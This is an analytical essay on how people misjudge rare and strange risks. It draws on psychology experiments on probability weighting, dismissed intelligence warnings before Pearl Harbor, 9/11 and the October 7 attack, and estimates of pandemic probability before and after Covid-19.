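The best-known evidence that people overestimate how often rare events happen is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In one experiment, people recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that road accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution kills 1,000. After they dropped four people with extreme answers, 39 remained in the first group and 31 in the second. The estimates in the table are geometric means, which a few huge answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.

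| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate by the road-accident group | Estimate by the electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. In the road-accident group, overestimates gave way to underestimates at about 800 deaths a year. This pattern can arise without any special attraction to rare events, because someone who knows almost nothing about botulism or asthma will give them similar figures, too high for the rarer cause and too low for the more common one. The reference figure also affected the estimates, and the group that heard the smaller number put botulism deaths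 at less than a quarter of the other group's estimate.

Vividness explains some errors that ignorance does not. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared each estimate with the typical estimate for causes of similar frequency. By that standard, both groups overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods and accidents, and underestimated deaths from asthma, diabetes and lightning. In a separate experiment, 63% of students thought botulism was a more likely cause of death than lightning, which killed about 52 times as many people. On the 184 days of local newspaper coverage that the researchers checked, the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. People the researchers warned about these sources of bias could not correct for them.

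For strange scenarios, the study's most important limit is that the researchers left out obscure or unfamiliar causes. Participants were given a list and had heard of nearly everything on it. The results are good evidence about how people judge rare events with familiar names, but not about how they judge threats they have never heard of or think ridiculous.

### Rare events in choices

People also give small probabilities extra weight when they make decisions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this into prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. In the 1992 version, a person who learns that an outcome has probability p acts as though it counted for

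w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

γ (gamma) measures how far people depart from stated probabilities, with a value of 1 meaning no departure. Tversky and Kahneman used the choices of 25 graduate students to estimate γ at 0.69 for losses. At that value, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.040, as if it were a 4% chance, and a 99% chance gets about 0.945. The difference between 99% and certainty therefore gets more than five times its true weight.

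These weights describe people's choices, not their beliefs. Someone can accept that the chance of a fire is 1% and still pay for insurance as though it were 4%. Their forecast would be calibrated even though they gave the fire too much weight when choosing. The formula is also a poor guide to the smallest probabilities. In their original 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people either overweight extremely unlikely events or ignore them.

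The overweighting depends on people being told the probability. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the probabilities, while the other half sampled outcomes by pressing buttons as often as they liked before making one real choice. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

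The students had typically sampled about 15 times across both options. A person who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the big loss, and may then choose as if it did not exist. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) summarises later research on this difference between description and experience. People who learn from experience generally choose as though they underestimate rare events, although not every study finds this. Even people who also have the full description often give more weight to what they have seen.

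However, experience does not push everyone the same way. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and many people have each watched a different place for 50 years. About 60% of them will never have seen it, and the other 40% will have seen it at least once. If people trust their own records, the first group will underrate the disaster, while the second will put its rate at 2% a year or more, at least twice the true rate.

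### Losses that end the game

Maier and colleagues point out that people can never learn about human extinction from experience, because anyone able to consider its probability is still alive. Earlier research gave no clear prediction about how people would treat such a risk. People overweight extreme outcomes and small stated probabilities, which should make them cautious. But they also tend to consider one choice at a time and overlook the future choices they would lose, which should make them reckless.

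An earlier experiment by Perfors and Van Dam in 2018 found both reactions. People chose between two lotteries, with a rare disaster that could wipe out their earnings but let them go on playing. When only the riskier lottery carried this disaster, people avoided that lottery even when it was the better bet. When both lotteries carried it, people preferred the riskier one even when it was the worse bet.

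Maier and colleagues designed a game in which players made 100 choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery paid a penny half the time. The risky one had a 47.5% chance of paying 10 pence, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing, and a 5% chance of making the player "extinct", so that they could earn nothing more. In one version, which 90 people played, extinct players kept what they had already won. In the other, which 67 people played, they lost it.

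The best strategy for the first version is to play safe and then switch to the risky lottery near the end, when few rounds are left to lose. Each extra risky round adds an average of 5 pence if the player survives all the risky rounds, while a safe round adds half a penny for certain. An extra risky round is therefore worth playing if the chance of surviving all the risky rounds is above one in ten. Since 0.95^44 is about 10.5% and 0.95^45 is about 9.9%, the ideal player makes 56 safe choices and then 44 risky ones.

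If players had followed this strategy, about 10% would have survived. In the experiment 23% did, so people took too little risk overall. They also took risks too early. Halfway through, when the safe lottery was still the best choice, an estimated 47% of choices were risky. Players came much closer to the best strategy when extinction wiped out everything. In that case, the best strategy is to take some risks at the start and become more cautious as winnings build up. It would produce a 67% survival rate, not significantly different from the 57% of players who survived.

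This is some evidence that people can take a final loss seriously. But the players knew that the chance was 5%, they could lose a few pounds at most, and the researchers had excluded 39 of 196 people for failing checks of attention or understanding. The game measured how people respond to a stated risk of extinction, not whether they would have thought of that risk themselves or what probability they would have given it. The extra caution in the first version also doesn't show that players overweighted the 5%, since they may simply have disliked an uncertain income.

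### Taleb's objection

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb thinks psychologists have drawn the wrong lesson from this research. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020), he argues that a yes-or-no forecast covers only whether an event happens, while the harm people face depends on how large it is. A person can overestimate the probability of an event and still underestimate the average loss from it.

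Suppose a flood has a 1% chance each year of causing at least $1 million in damage. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $10,000, but that counts every such flood as if it did exactly $1 million of damage. If damage follows a bell curve centred on zero, the mistake is small, because losses far beyond the threshold are extremely rare. Taleb calculates that the correct figure is only 14% higher. Many real losses instead have "fat tails", meaning that very large ones are rare but still common enough to dominate the average. In one standard fat-tailed model, the Pareto distribution, the average loss beyond a threshold is the threshold multiplied by

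α / (α − 1)

where a smaller α (alpha) means a fatter tail. For α = 1.16, which matches the rule of thumb that 20% of people own 80% of the land, the factor is 7.25. The expected loss from the flood is therefore $72,500.

Prospect theory holds that people overweight small probabilities. Someone who treats a 1% chance of a flood as if it were 4%, but imagines only a flood that does $1 million in damage, values the risk at $40,000. They have overweighted the probability fourfold and still underestimated the expected loss by almost half. Psychologists who looked only at the probability would say that this person worries too much.

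Taleb also suggests that people who overestimate deaths from botulism or floods may be combining probability and severity into one answer, as they would have to in real life. This is less convincing as an explanation of the 1978 results, because Lichtenstein and colleagues asked for a number of deaths, which already includes severity, and excluded causes whose death tolls varied widely from year to year. Severity also does not explain why people underestimated the number of Americans killed by heart disease by a factor of about 28.

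The objection does not change what calibration or underweighting mean, but it limits what anyone can conclude from good calibration. A forecaster may be exactly right about how often wars, pandemics or crashes will happen and badly wrong about how much harm they will do. Human extinction is unusual because it does not vary in scale, so the probability matters more for extinction than for disasters that do.

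### The same scenario before and after someone names it

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments put people in different situations. A scenario that nobody has mentioned is part of "all other problems", and the car experiment suggests that people greatly underestimate the probability of that category. Most people who have only their own experience to go on will never have seen a given rare event and will act as though it could not happen.

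Once a researcher lists a scenario as a separate item, people tend to overweight it instead of underweighting it. Naming it makes them think of evidence for it, vivid stories or heavy news coverage raise their estimates further, and they give small stated probabilities extra weight when they make choices. When surveyed about their fears, people can therefore overrate a danger they would have left out of a plan the day before.

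An absurd scenario is still unprecedented and hard to picture after someone names it, and both of these lower people's estimates of its probability. These experiments cannot show whether that effect is larger or smaller than the boost from naming, because the ones that measured naming asked about familiar subjects (heart disease, homicide and car batteries). Officials outside the laboratory also don't get a complete list of threats to rate. They have to think of a surprise attack themselves or hear about it from someone whose warning may sound ridiculous.

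## Surprise attacks and the warnings that were dismissed

Governments have often failed to stop attacks that their own officials had described in advance. Before Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, someone in government had written down or simulated something close to what happened. Failure to consider such attacks therefore explains less than people often assume. It is harder to tell whether officials dismissed the warnings because they sounded strange or for some other reason.

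### Pearl Harbor

American officers had imagined an attack on Hawaii long before December 1941. In June 1940 the Army put its Hawaiian garrison on alert for a raid from across the Pacific, which never came. In January 1941 Navy Secretary Frank Knox wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. Two months later the air commanders in Hawaii warned that carrier aircraft might strike at dawn.

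That same January the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, passed on a rumour that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor by surprise if relations broke down. Naval intelligence forwarded it to the fleet's commander with a note dismissing it on the grounds that nothing in the known positions of Japanese forces pointed to such a move. Japanese officers had only just begun to work on the idea.

By late November 1941, officials in Washington expected Japan to attack within days, but not in Hawaii. The Navy's "war warning" of November 27 listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula in Southeast Asia and Borneo as possible targets. The Army's commander in Hawaii worried mainly about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb.

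Wohlstetter argued that the United States had plenty of signals pointing to the attack but lost them in noise, her term for the irrelevant or misleading signs around them. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. After the attack this looked like preparation for a bombing raid, but at the time Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in many other ports too, and officials could read the message as more diligent spying. Because the signs pointed in many directions, analysts tended to pick out the ones that fitted what they already expected.

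Noise can hide an ordinary attack as easily as a bizarre one, so this explanation does not depend on the attack seeming strange. A. R. Northridge's essay *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, which the CIA released in 1993, offers stronger evidence that strangeness mattered. Northridge blamed a stereotype of the Japanese as incompetent. Many Americans believed that Japanese pilots could not see well enough to fly or bomb, and that Japan's newest warships had been built from stolen, deliberately faulty British plans and had capsized at launch. Foreign officers who watched the war in China had seen Japanese forces fight well, and presumably reported it, but the stereotype survived. Around the time of the attack, a military intelligence assessment mentioned that Japanese cruisers might raid shipping in the Gulf of Panama, but not that Japanese surface ships might approach Hawaii.

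That assessment neglected a scenario that other officers had considered months earlier. The stereotype made an attack seem ridiculous by making the attacker seem ridiculous, which is close to what Schelling described. But the stereotype was also a false belief about what Japan could do, and anyone who held it would have thought a Japanese attack on any well-defended target unlikely, even if the attack was conventional.

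Northridge also tells of a professor with no access to secrets who said in a public lecture on December 5 that Japan would probably attack that weekend and raid Hawaii as a diversion. Northridge offers this as evidence that ordinary reasoning could have foreseen the attack. But it could equally have been a lucky guess, remembered while many other lectures were forgotten.

### What officials had imagined before September 11

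The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, reported in 2004 that the government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and considered the failure of imagination the most important. But its report also describes earlier cases in which terrorists or officials had thought of using a plane as a weapon. In 1994 Algerian hijackers seized an Air France airliner, apparently meaning to crash it into the Eiffel Tower or blow it up over Paris. A plotter caught in the Philippines in 1995 talked about flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington.

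In 1999, intelligence analysts at the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration considered whether Osama bin Laden's followers might carry out a suicide hijacking. They judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. They had examined the scenario and reasoned sensibly from past hijackings, but their argument failed because the September 11 hijackers did not want to bargain.

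The planning of a military exercise in 2001, a few months before the attacks, provides better evidence of people reacting to a scenario's strangeness. Someone proposed simulating a hijacked airliner crashing into the Pentagon. Staff officers rejected the idea as "too unrealistic", according to an officer's email published in 2004 by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The officer also gave a more ordinary reason, that another command feared the scenario would distract from the exercise's purpose.

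The 9/11 Commission's criticism was narrower than its famous phrase about a failure of imagination suggests. Several people had thought of aircraft as weapons, but the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might carry out such an attack or which signs, such as suspects taking flying lessons, would reveal a plot. In the summer of 2001 the agency warned forcefully that bin Laden was about to strike, but most officials expected the attack to happen overseas.

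### The Jericho Wall plan

On October 7, 2023, about 5,500 attackers crossed from Gaza into Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence, according to Israeli army findings reported in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, had been discussing a large attack since its 2014 war with Israel.

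Israeli intelligence first found Hamas's invasion plan, which became known as "Jericho Wall", in 2018. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that the information reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that year. The 2018 material was mostly conceptual, but in May 2022 Military Intelligence obtained a more detailed version with clearer operational elements.

Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the kind of force Hamas wanted to build, rather than an attack it meant to carry out soon. The army's Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice in 2022. That November, Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, summed up its thinking in a document of about 60 pages. Only one page raised the possibility of a large assault above ground, and it used the word "raid" instead of "invasion".

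Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack had six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers. The actual attack had at least 14 times as many breaches and roughly a hundred times as many attackers. The planners had considered that Hamas might cross the border without warning, but only on a scale they were used to.

In late May 2023 two companies of Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, held an exercise in front of senior commanders. They practised shooting down aircraft, attacking an army base and killing everyone in it, and capturing a mock kibbutz, where they raised the Hamas flag over the synagogue. On July 6, V., a career analyst of Hamas in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, sent superiors an email about the exercise, headed "Death in a Kibbutz, at Any Cost". V. had compared the exercise with intelligence collected over a long period and concluded that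 Hamas was preparing an attack on several fronts, far larger than the army had planned for (Kempinski 2026, *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*).

The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, a lieutenant colonel, dismissed V.'s warnings as a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, translate a lieutenant colonel's reply to V. more mildly, as "It sounds imaginary to me."

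Around the end of September 2023, V. tried again, writing that Hamas had forces trained to carry out the plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The division's intelligence officer replied that a raid was unlikely and put off discussing it until after Sukkot, a week-long Jewish festival that ended the day before the attack.

Hamas fighters gradually switched on 45 Israeli SIM cards, starting on the evening of October 5. Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, discounted this because a similar number had been switched on at the same time a year earlier. At 3:03 a.m. on October 7, the agency told other security bodies that the phones, together with other signs, might point to a Hamas attack. It sent a team south, but the team was far too small to stop the attack that began at 6:29.

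V.'s superior dismissed the scenario after hearing it, but some senior officers neglected it because nobody had told them about it. Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, has said that he learned of Jericho Wall only in late October, after the war had begun. The head of the army's Operations Division was never briefed on it either, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Troops on the border were also unprepared: Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF probe*, reports that soldiers at the Paga outpost, where 18 died, had never trained for a large-scale assault.

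### The army's inquiries

In February 2025 the army released a summary of its own investigation. "We did not even imagine such a scenario," a military official told journalists, according to Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*. This cannot be true of the whole army, since its intelligence branch had held the plan for years, but it may be true of the generals who never saw it. Krämer (2025) reports in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* that the investigators also found nobody had challenged the prevailing view of Hamas by discussing the question "what if we're wrong?"

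Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, asked a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman to assess the quality of the army's investigations. The committee reviewed 25 of them, interviewed about 80 officials and reported in November 2025. It identified six main causes of the failure, including a mistaken picture of Hamas, poor intelligence work and a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall. According to Israel National News, it concluded that the surprise "did not result from a lack of intelligence", because the army already had information that could have prompted an alert if analysts had handled it professionally. The committee added that the army had still not properly investigated its handling of Jericho Wall.

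Zamir then gave that question to a panel led by another retired general, Roni Numa. Fabian, in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*, notes that the army had dismissed Hamas's plans as "unrealistic and unfeasible". In July 2026 Numa made the first public remarks about the panel's work, reported in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). He said that the army had failed to realise that it did not understand Hamas, and criticised officers who thought speech-to-text software could replace people who knew Arabic and the culture of Gaza. The investigation was still unfinished, and the panel does not appear to have published its conclusions by early October 2026. Most of what is known about its evidence comes from press accounts of testimony, and witnesses who might face dismissal have reason to stress what they were not told.

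### Was it the strangeness?

The most common explanation for Israel's failure to anticipate the October 7 attack is that its leaders held a fixed theory about Hamas. Hanauer and Connell found that Israeli leaders believed Hamas was content to govern Gaza while its economy grew modestly, and that it lacked the strength for a large attack. Anyone who believed this would have given an invasion a low probability even if it had sounded ordinary. Israel had made the same kind of mistake in 1973 about a conventional attack by Egypt and Syria, so a fixed theory can lead people to dismiss warnings that don't sound strange.

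But the theory does not explain why the army took the threat of rockets from Gaza seriously and not the threat of a ground assault. According to Ynet, the General Staff saw Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets as the main danger and devoted most intelligence resources to them. If officers had simply thought Hamas was deterred, they should have discounted the rockets too. Hamas had repeatedly fired rockets at Israel but had never overrun a military division. Hanauer and Connell likewise criticise Israeli intelligence for emphasising tactics that Hamas had already used.

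This contrast is some of the best evidence that unfamiliarity itself lowered the army's estimate. It is not conclusive, because thousands of the rockets could reach Tel Aviv, and a general could reasonably have given them priority for that reason alone.

Deception by Hamas also contributed. Hamas had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, which made it look restrained. In the weeks before the attack, protesters gathered at the border fence, and the army later concluded that the demonstrations had been cover for planting explosives. An analyst misled in this way has weighed the evidence and reached the wrong answer, which is different from refusing to look. But Israel had both the plan and V.'s report of the kibbutz exercise, and deception cannot explain why they were dismissed.

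Rank probably mattered more. Only two or three fairly junior noncommissioned officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan, according to testimony to Numa's panel. Hanauer and Connell blame a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, especially from women, including the soldiers who watched the border. When Zamir gave V. an award in October 2026, he told commanders not to allow "intellectual tyranny". Still, the Turgeman committee found that senior officers had warned in 2023 that Israel's deterrence was weakening, and the army had not changed its readiness in response to those warnings either.

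Officials seem to have dismissed the warning because they thought the attack too unlikely to justify committing even modest resources, rather than because they lacked the resources to act. Israel did move intelligence resources away from Gaza because its leaders ranked Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank as greater threats. However, people familiar with the panel's discussions told Ynet that Southern Command might have asked for more troops, and got them, if its commanders had known that the plan had been in development for five or six years.

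The direct evidence that officials rejected the plan because it seemed strange is mostly the words they used, "imaginary" and "unrealistic". Those words describe how a scenario sounds, but a busy officer could also use them as shorthand for a considered view of what Hamas was able to do. We can't tell from a short reply whether the officer had first weighed the report of the exercise.

In September 2023 the Israeli army set up "red teams", groups whose job is to challenge their own side's assumptions, to question the belief that Hamas was deterred. At the end of the month they largely endorsed that belief. They may have done so because Hamas's deception was good or because they shared the assumptions they were supposed to challenge, but they had not simply refused to consider an attack.

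The dismissal of an attack on this scale is harder to explain without reference to its strangeness. The theory that Hamas wanted calm counts against a raid by several dozen fighters as well as an invasion by thousands, yet Southern Command planned for the raid. An invasion is harder to organise, so it should have been judged less likely than a raid, but that did not make it "imaginary", especially once Hamas had practised capturing a kibbutz. Most plausibly, the theory about Hamas made officers doubt any attack, and the unprecedented size of this one made them stop considering it. Because both influences pushed in the same direction, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

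### Threats that were not there

Intelligence services also warn of threats that do not exist. In October 2002 American agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission said in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

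An earlier surprise helped cause this error. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American analysts had thought. Having been too complacent about Saddam Hussein once, analysts were more willing to believe the worst the next time.

Analysts overrated the danger from Iraq's weapons and gave too little thought to the odd explanation that proved true. An Iraq with chemical weapons was alarming but familiar, since Saddam had used them in the 1980s. In the stranger, true scenario, he had destroyed his weapons and then obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it, partly to keep Iran guessing. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure, argued that this possibility seemed so implausible that few analysts considered it seriously.

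Some predicted attacks have not happened. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the political scientist Graham Allison wrote that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. No such attack occurred in that decade. A forecast just above 50% should fail almost half the time, so this is only slight evidence against it. But histories of surprise attacks leave out false alarms like this one.

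### Why Betts thinks failures are inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst intelligence failures usually happen when leaders interpret ambiguous evidence and decide what to do about it, and seldom come from a lack of warning. No reorganisation can remove the ambiguity, and each remedy has drawbacks. A more sensitive warning system, for example, reduces the risk of surprise but produces more false alarms, and after enough of them people stop listening.

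In May 1973, Israel mobilised part of its reserves because it feared an Egyptian attack. The mobilisation cost millions of dollars, and no attack came. The head of military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, and the outcome made his judgement look sound. In October he again said that war was unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked that month.

The Shin Bet's reaction to the SIM cards followed a similar logic, and a calculation shows the flaw in it. The real figures are unknown, so these are invented. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night was one in 1,000, and that Hamas switched on its SIM cards before every attack and on one quiet night in 100. In 100,000 nights there would be 100 attacks and about 1,000 false alarms, so the chance of an attack when the cards came on would be about 9%. An agent who remembered a previous false alarm would be right to think another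 one likely, but the danger would still be about 90 times greater than on an average night. A 9% chance would easily justify waking the garrison, though perhaps not calling up the reserves.

Betts also argued that always planning for the worst case would be ruinously expensive, might frighten an opponent into the attack it was meant to prevent, and would not help planners decide which worst case to prepare for. Appointing someone to argue against the majority does not help either once it becomes a ritual that everyone politely ignores. The Israeli red teams failed differently, by agreeing with the majority. Betts concluded that reforms can improve results only slightly and that countries must learn to tolerate some disasters.

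This argument is convincing about intelligence failures in general but is little help in judging any particular one. Some failures will happen under any system, just as some car accidents will, but a driver can still be at fault for a particular one. The Turgeman committee thought the army already had enough information to raise an alert before October 7, and putting a few more companies of soldiers on the border would not have required planning for every worst case.

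Israel has since accepted much of the burden that Betts described. Arutz Sheva (2026), in a Hebrew report on Zamir's conference about the lessons of October 7, quotes the chief of staff as saying that the army's standard planning scenario is now a war that begins by surprise. Zamir said that this requires a larger army and action against serious threats while they are still forming. Acting that early depends on estimates of an enemy's intentions, and an estimate of that kind was wrong in the case of Iraq.

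### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

These cases show that officials sometimes dismiss strange warnings that turn out to be correct. They cannot show whether officials do this too often, because the cases were chosen in hindsight and leave out the strange warnings that the same officials rightly dismissed.

Suppose an intelligence service gives every strange warning a 1% chance of being right, and five of the warnings it dismisses over some decades come true. If it dismissed 500 in all, its estimate was exactly right. If it dismissed only 50, the true rate was 10%, and the service underweighted strange warnings by a factor of ten. If it dismissed 5,000, the true rate was 0.1%, and it overweighted them by a factor of ten. A historian who studied only the five disasters could not tell which of these had happened.

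V.'s warning raises the same problem. How much attention the lieutenant colonel should have given it depends partly on how many other alarming reports reached the Gaza Division in those years and how many were right, and the army has not published that record. V. was a veteran specialist with evidence from an actual exercise, so the warning deserved more weight than an average one.

Even a full record of warnings would be hard to score, because a warning can be right about an enemy's intentions even if no attack follows. Investigators learned during the war that Hamas had come close to carrying out its invasion plan, Jericho Wall, at least twice before, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023, and that neither the Shin Bet nor Military Intelligence had noticed. An analyst who predicted an invasion in April 2022 would have had good reason to, but the warning would have been recorded as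 a false alarm.

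## Pandemics: what was expected before and during Covid-19

Officials who dismiss a warning of attack seldom write down how likely they think the attack is. The record is better for pandemics, because specialists published yearly probabilities before Covid-19 and forecasters recorded their expectations while it spread. We can therefore ask separately whether experts gave a pandemic too low a probability and whether governments prepared for the probability they had. A government that does not act on a fair estimate is unprepared, but it has not neglected or dismissed the scenario.

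### The yearly chance of a pandemic

Before Covid, the simplest estimates of pandemic risk came from counting past pandemics. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* (2005) assumed one influenza pandemic every 33 years, or 3% a year, based on the three in the previous century. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, counted six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of humanity, or roughly 2% a year. They also cited a model built for insurers that estimated a 0.5–1% yearly chance of a repeat of the 1918 influenza, which killed at least 20 million people.

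After Covid began, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a more elaborate method in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They compiled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, before modern vaccines and drugs could cut them short, and measured each one's intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year. Combining this with how often new epidemics had started since 2000, they estimated that an epidemic as intense as Covid should occur about once every 59 years. William Pan, one of the team, said in Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* that they "were really surprised".

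Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year for *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), a paper for the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. A respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as Covid began in 2–3% of them. An earlier version of this work, described in the Center's *The Next Pandemic Could Come Soon and Be Deadlier* (2021), gave 2.5–3.3%. The forecasting company Airfinity put the chance of such a pandemic by 2033 at 27.5%, according to Fortune's *Disease forecasters are convinced there's a 27% chance of another COVID-like pandemic* (2023).

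A small yearly chance of a pandemic becomes a large one over decades. At 2% a year, the chance of 25 years without a pandemic is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. At 3% a year, it is about 53%. Adding up the yearly chances would overstate the risk, at 50% and 75%, because some 25-year periods would contain more than one pandemic. The 40% and 53% figures assume that the risk stays constant and that the years are independent of each other. Madhav and colleagues suspect that the risk is rising, because people travel more and have more contact with wild animals.

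| Estimate | Event | Chance in a year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' model in Fan and colleagues | As deadly as 1918 | 0.5–1% | 12–22% |
| Marani and colleagues | As intense as 1918 | 0.25% | 6% |
| Marani and colleagues | As intense as Covid | 1.7% | 35% |
| Madhav and colleagues | As deadly as Covid | 2–3% | 40–53% |
| Madhav and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | 4.2% | 66% |
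| Madhav and colleagues | At least 100 million deaths | 0.6% | 14% |
| Airfinity, in Fortune | As deadly as Covid | 3.2% | 55% |

Part of the spread comes from disagreement about how many people Covid killed. Countries reported 5.4 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 14.8 million more people died in those years than past trends implied. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, a yearly chance of 2–3% corresponds to a pandemic that kills roughly 20 to 35 million people. If Covid killed fewer than that, their headline estimate of the yearly chance of another pandemic as deadly as Covid is too low.

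These figures are not evidence that specialists had badly underrated pandemics. The counts available before 2020 gave 2–3% a year, about the same as the later simulations, although those counts included pandemics milder than Covid. But the people who publish such estimates are the most likely to take the danger seriously. Many public figures called Covid a "once in a century" event, which implies 1% a year and a 22% chance over 25 years, about half the chance in the simulations.

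There is even less sign that people underrated the most extreme pandemics. An informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes found a median estimate of 5% for a natural pandemic killing more than a billion people before 2100, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*. If Marani and colleagues' curve holds that far out, a pandemic that killed a billion people over two years would occur about once in 2,200 years, which gives about a 4% chance by 2100. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, however, a pandemic that killed even 220 million people occurred only once in 1,000 years. The survey's estimate was therefore close to the first model's and probably far above the second's.

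### Exercises, warnings and a first-place ranking

Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed a pandemic in a four-stage exercise called Crimson Contagion. The last stage involved local, state and federal officials and private companies (City of Chicago, 2019). In the scenario, H7N9, a bird flu virus, began to spread steadily between people. Air travellers carried it out of China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Political Wire (2020) quotes a New York Times report that a draft assessment from October 2019 showed how "underfunded, underprepared and uncoordinated" the federal response would be. The department's final account, the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of Covid.

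Another exercise that October, Event 201, came even closer to what happened, because its fictional virus was a coronavirus that had jumped from animals to people. Axios' *We should have seen the coronavirus coming* (2020) cited it as evidence that the pandemic had been "utterly predictable". But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) stressed that the organisers had explicitly said it was not a prediction. Scientists could foresee that a pandemic would come, but with a yearly probability of 2–3%, nobody could have known that it would come in 2020.

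Officials found a pandemic plausible enough to rehearse for months, whereas Pentagon staff officers rejected the hijacking scenario as too unrealistic. The rehearsal showed officials what was missing, but unfamiliar kinds of pandemic got less attention. Britain's public inquiry into Covid concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza. Fan and colleagues had recommended the same focus in 2017, and with reason, since influenza still accounts for almost twice as many expected deaths as coronaviruses in the later simulations. Giving influenza priority was sensible, but the plans treated the most likely disease as the only one.

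The Global Health Security Index, published on October 24, 2019, ranked the United States first among 195 countries for its ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, with a score of 83.5 out of 100. The average score was 40.2, and the index's publishers warned that no country was fully prepared, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). After Covid struck, the publishers pointed out in *The U.S. and COVID-19* that the country had scored badly on some measures that turned out to matter, ranking 175th for access to healthcare and scoring zero for public confidence in government. It scored well on detecting disease, but the index had not examined testing by individual states.

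*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared the major EU countries and the United Kingdom, and found that higher scores on the index at first went with more Covid deaths per person. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries and found that higher scores on the 2021 edition went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened when the paper analysed rich and poorer countries separately, so much of it may reflect wealth. A high score shows that a country has laboratories and plans, but not how likely its government thought a pandemic was or whether it would use what it had.

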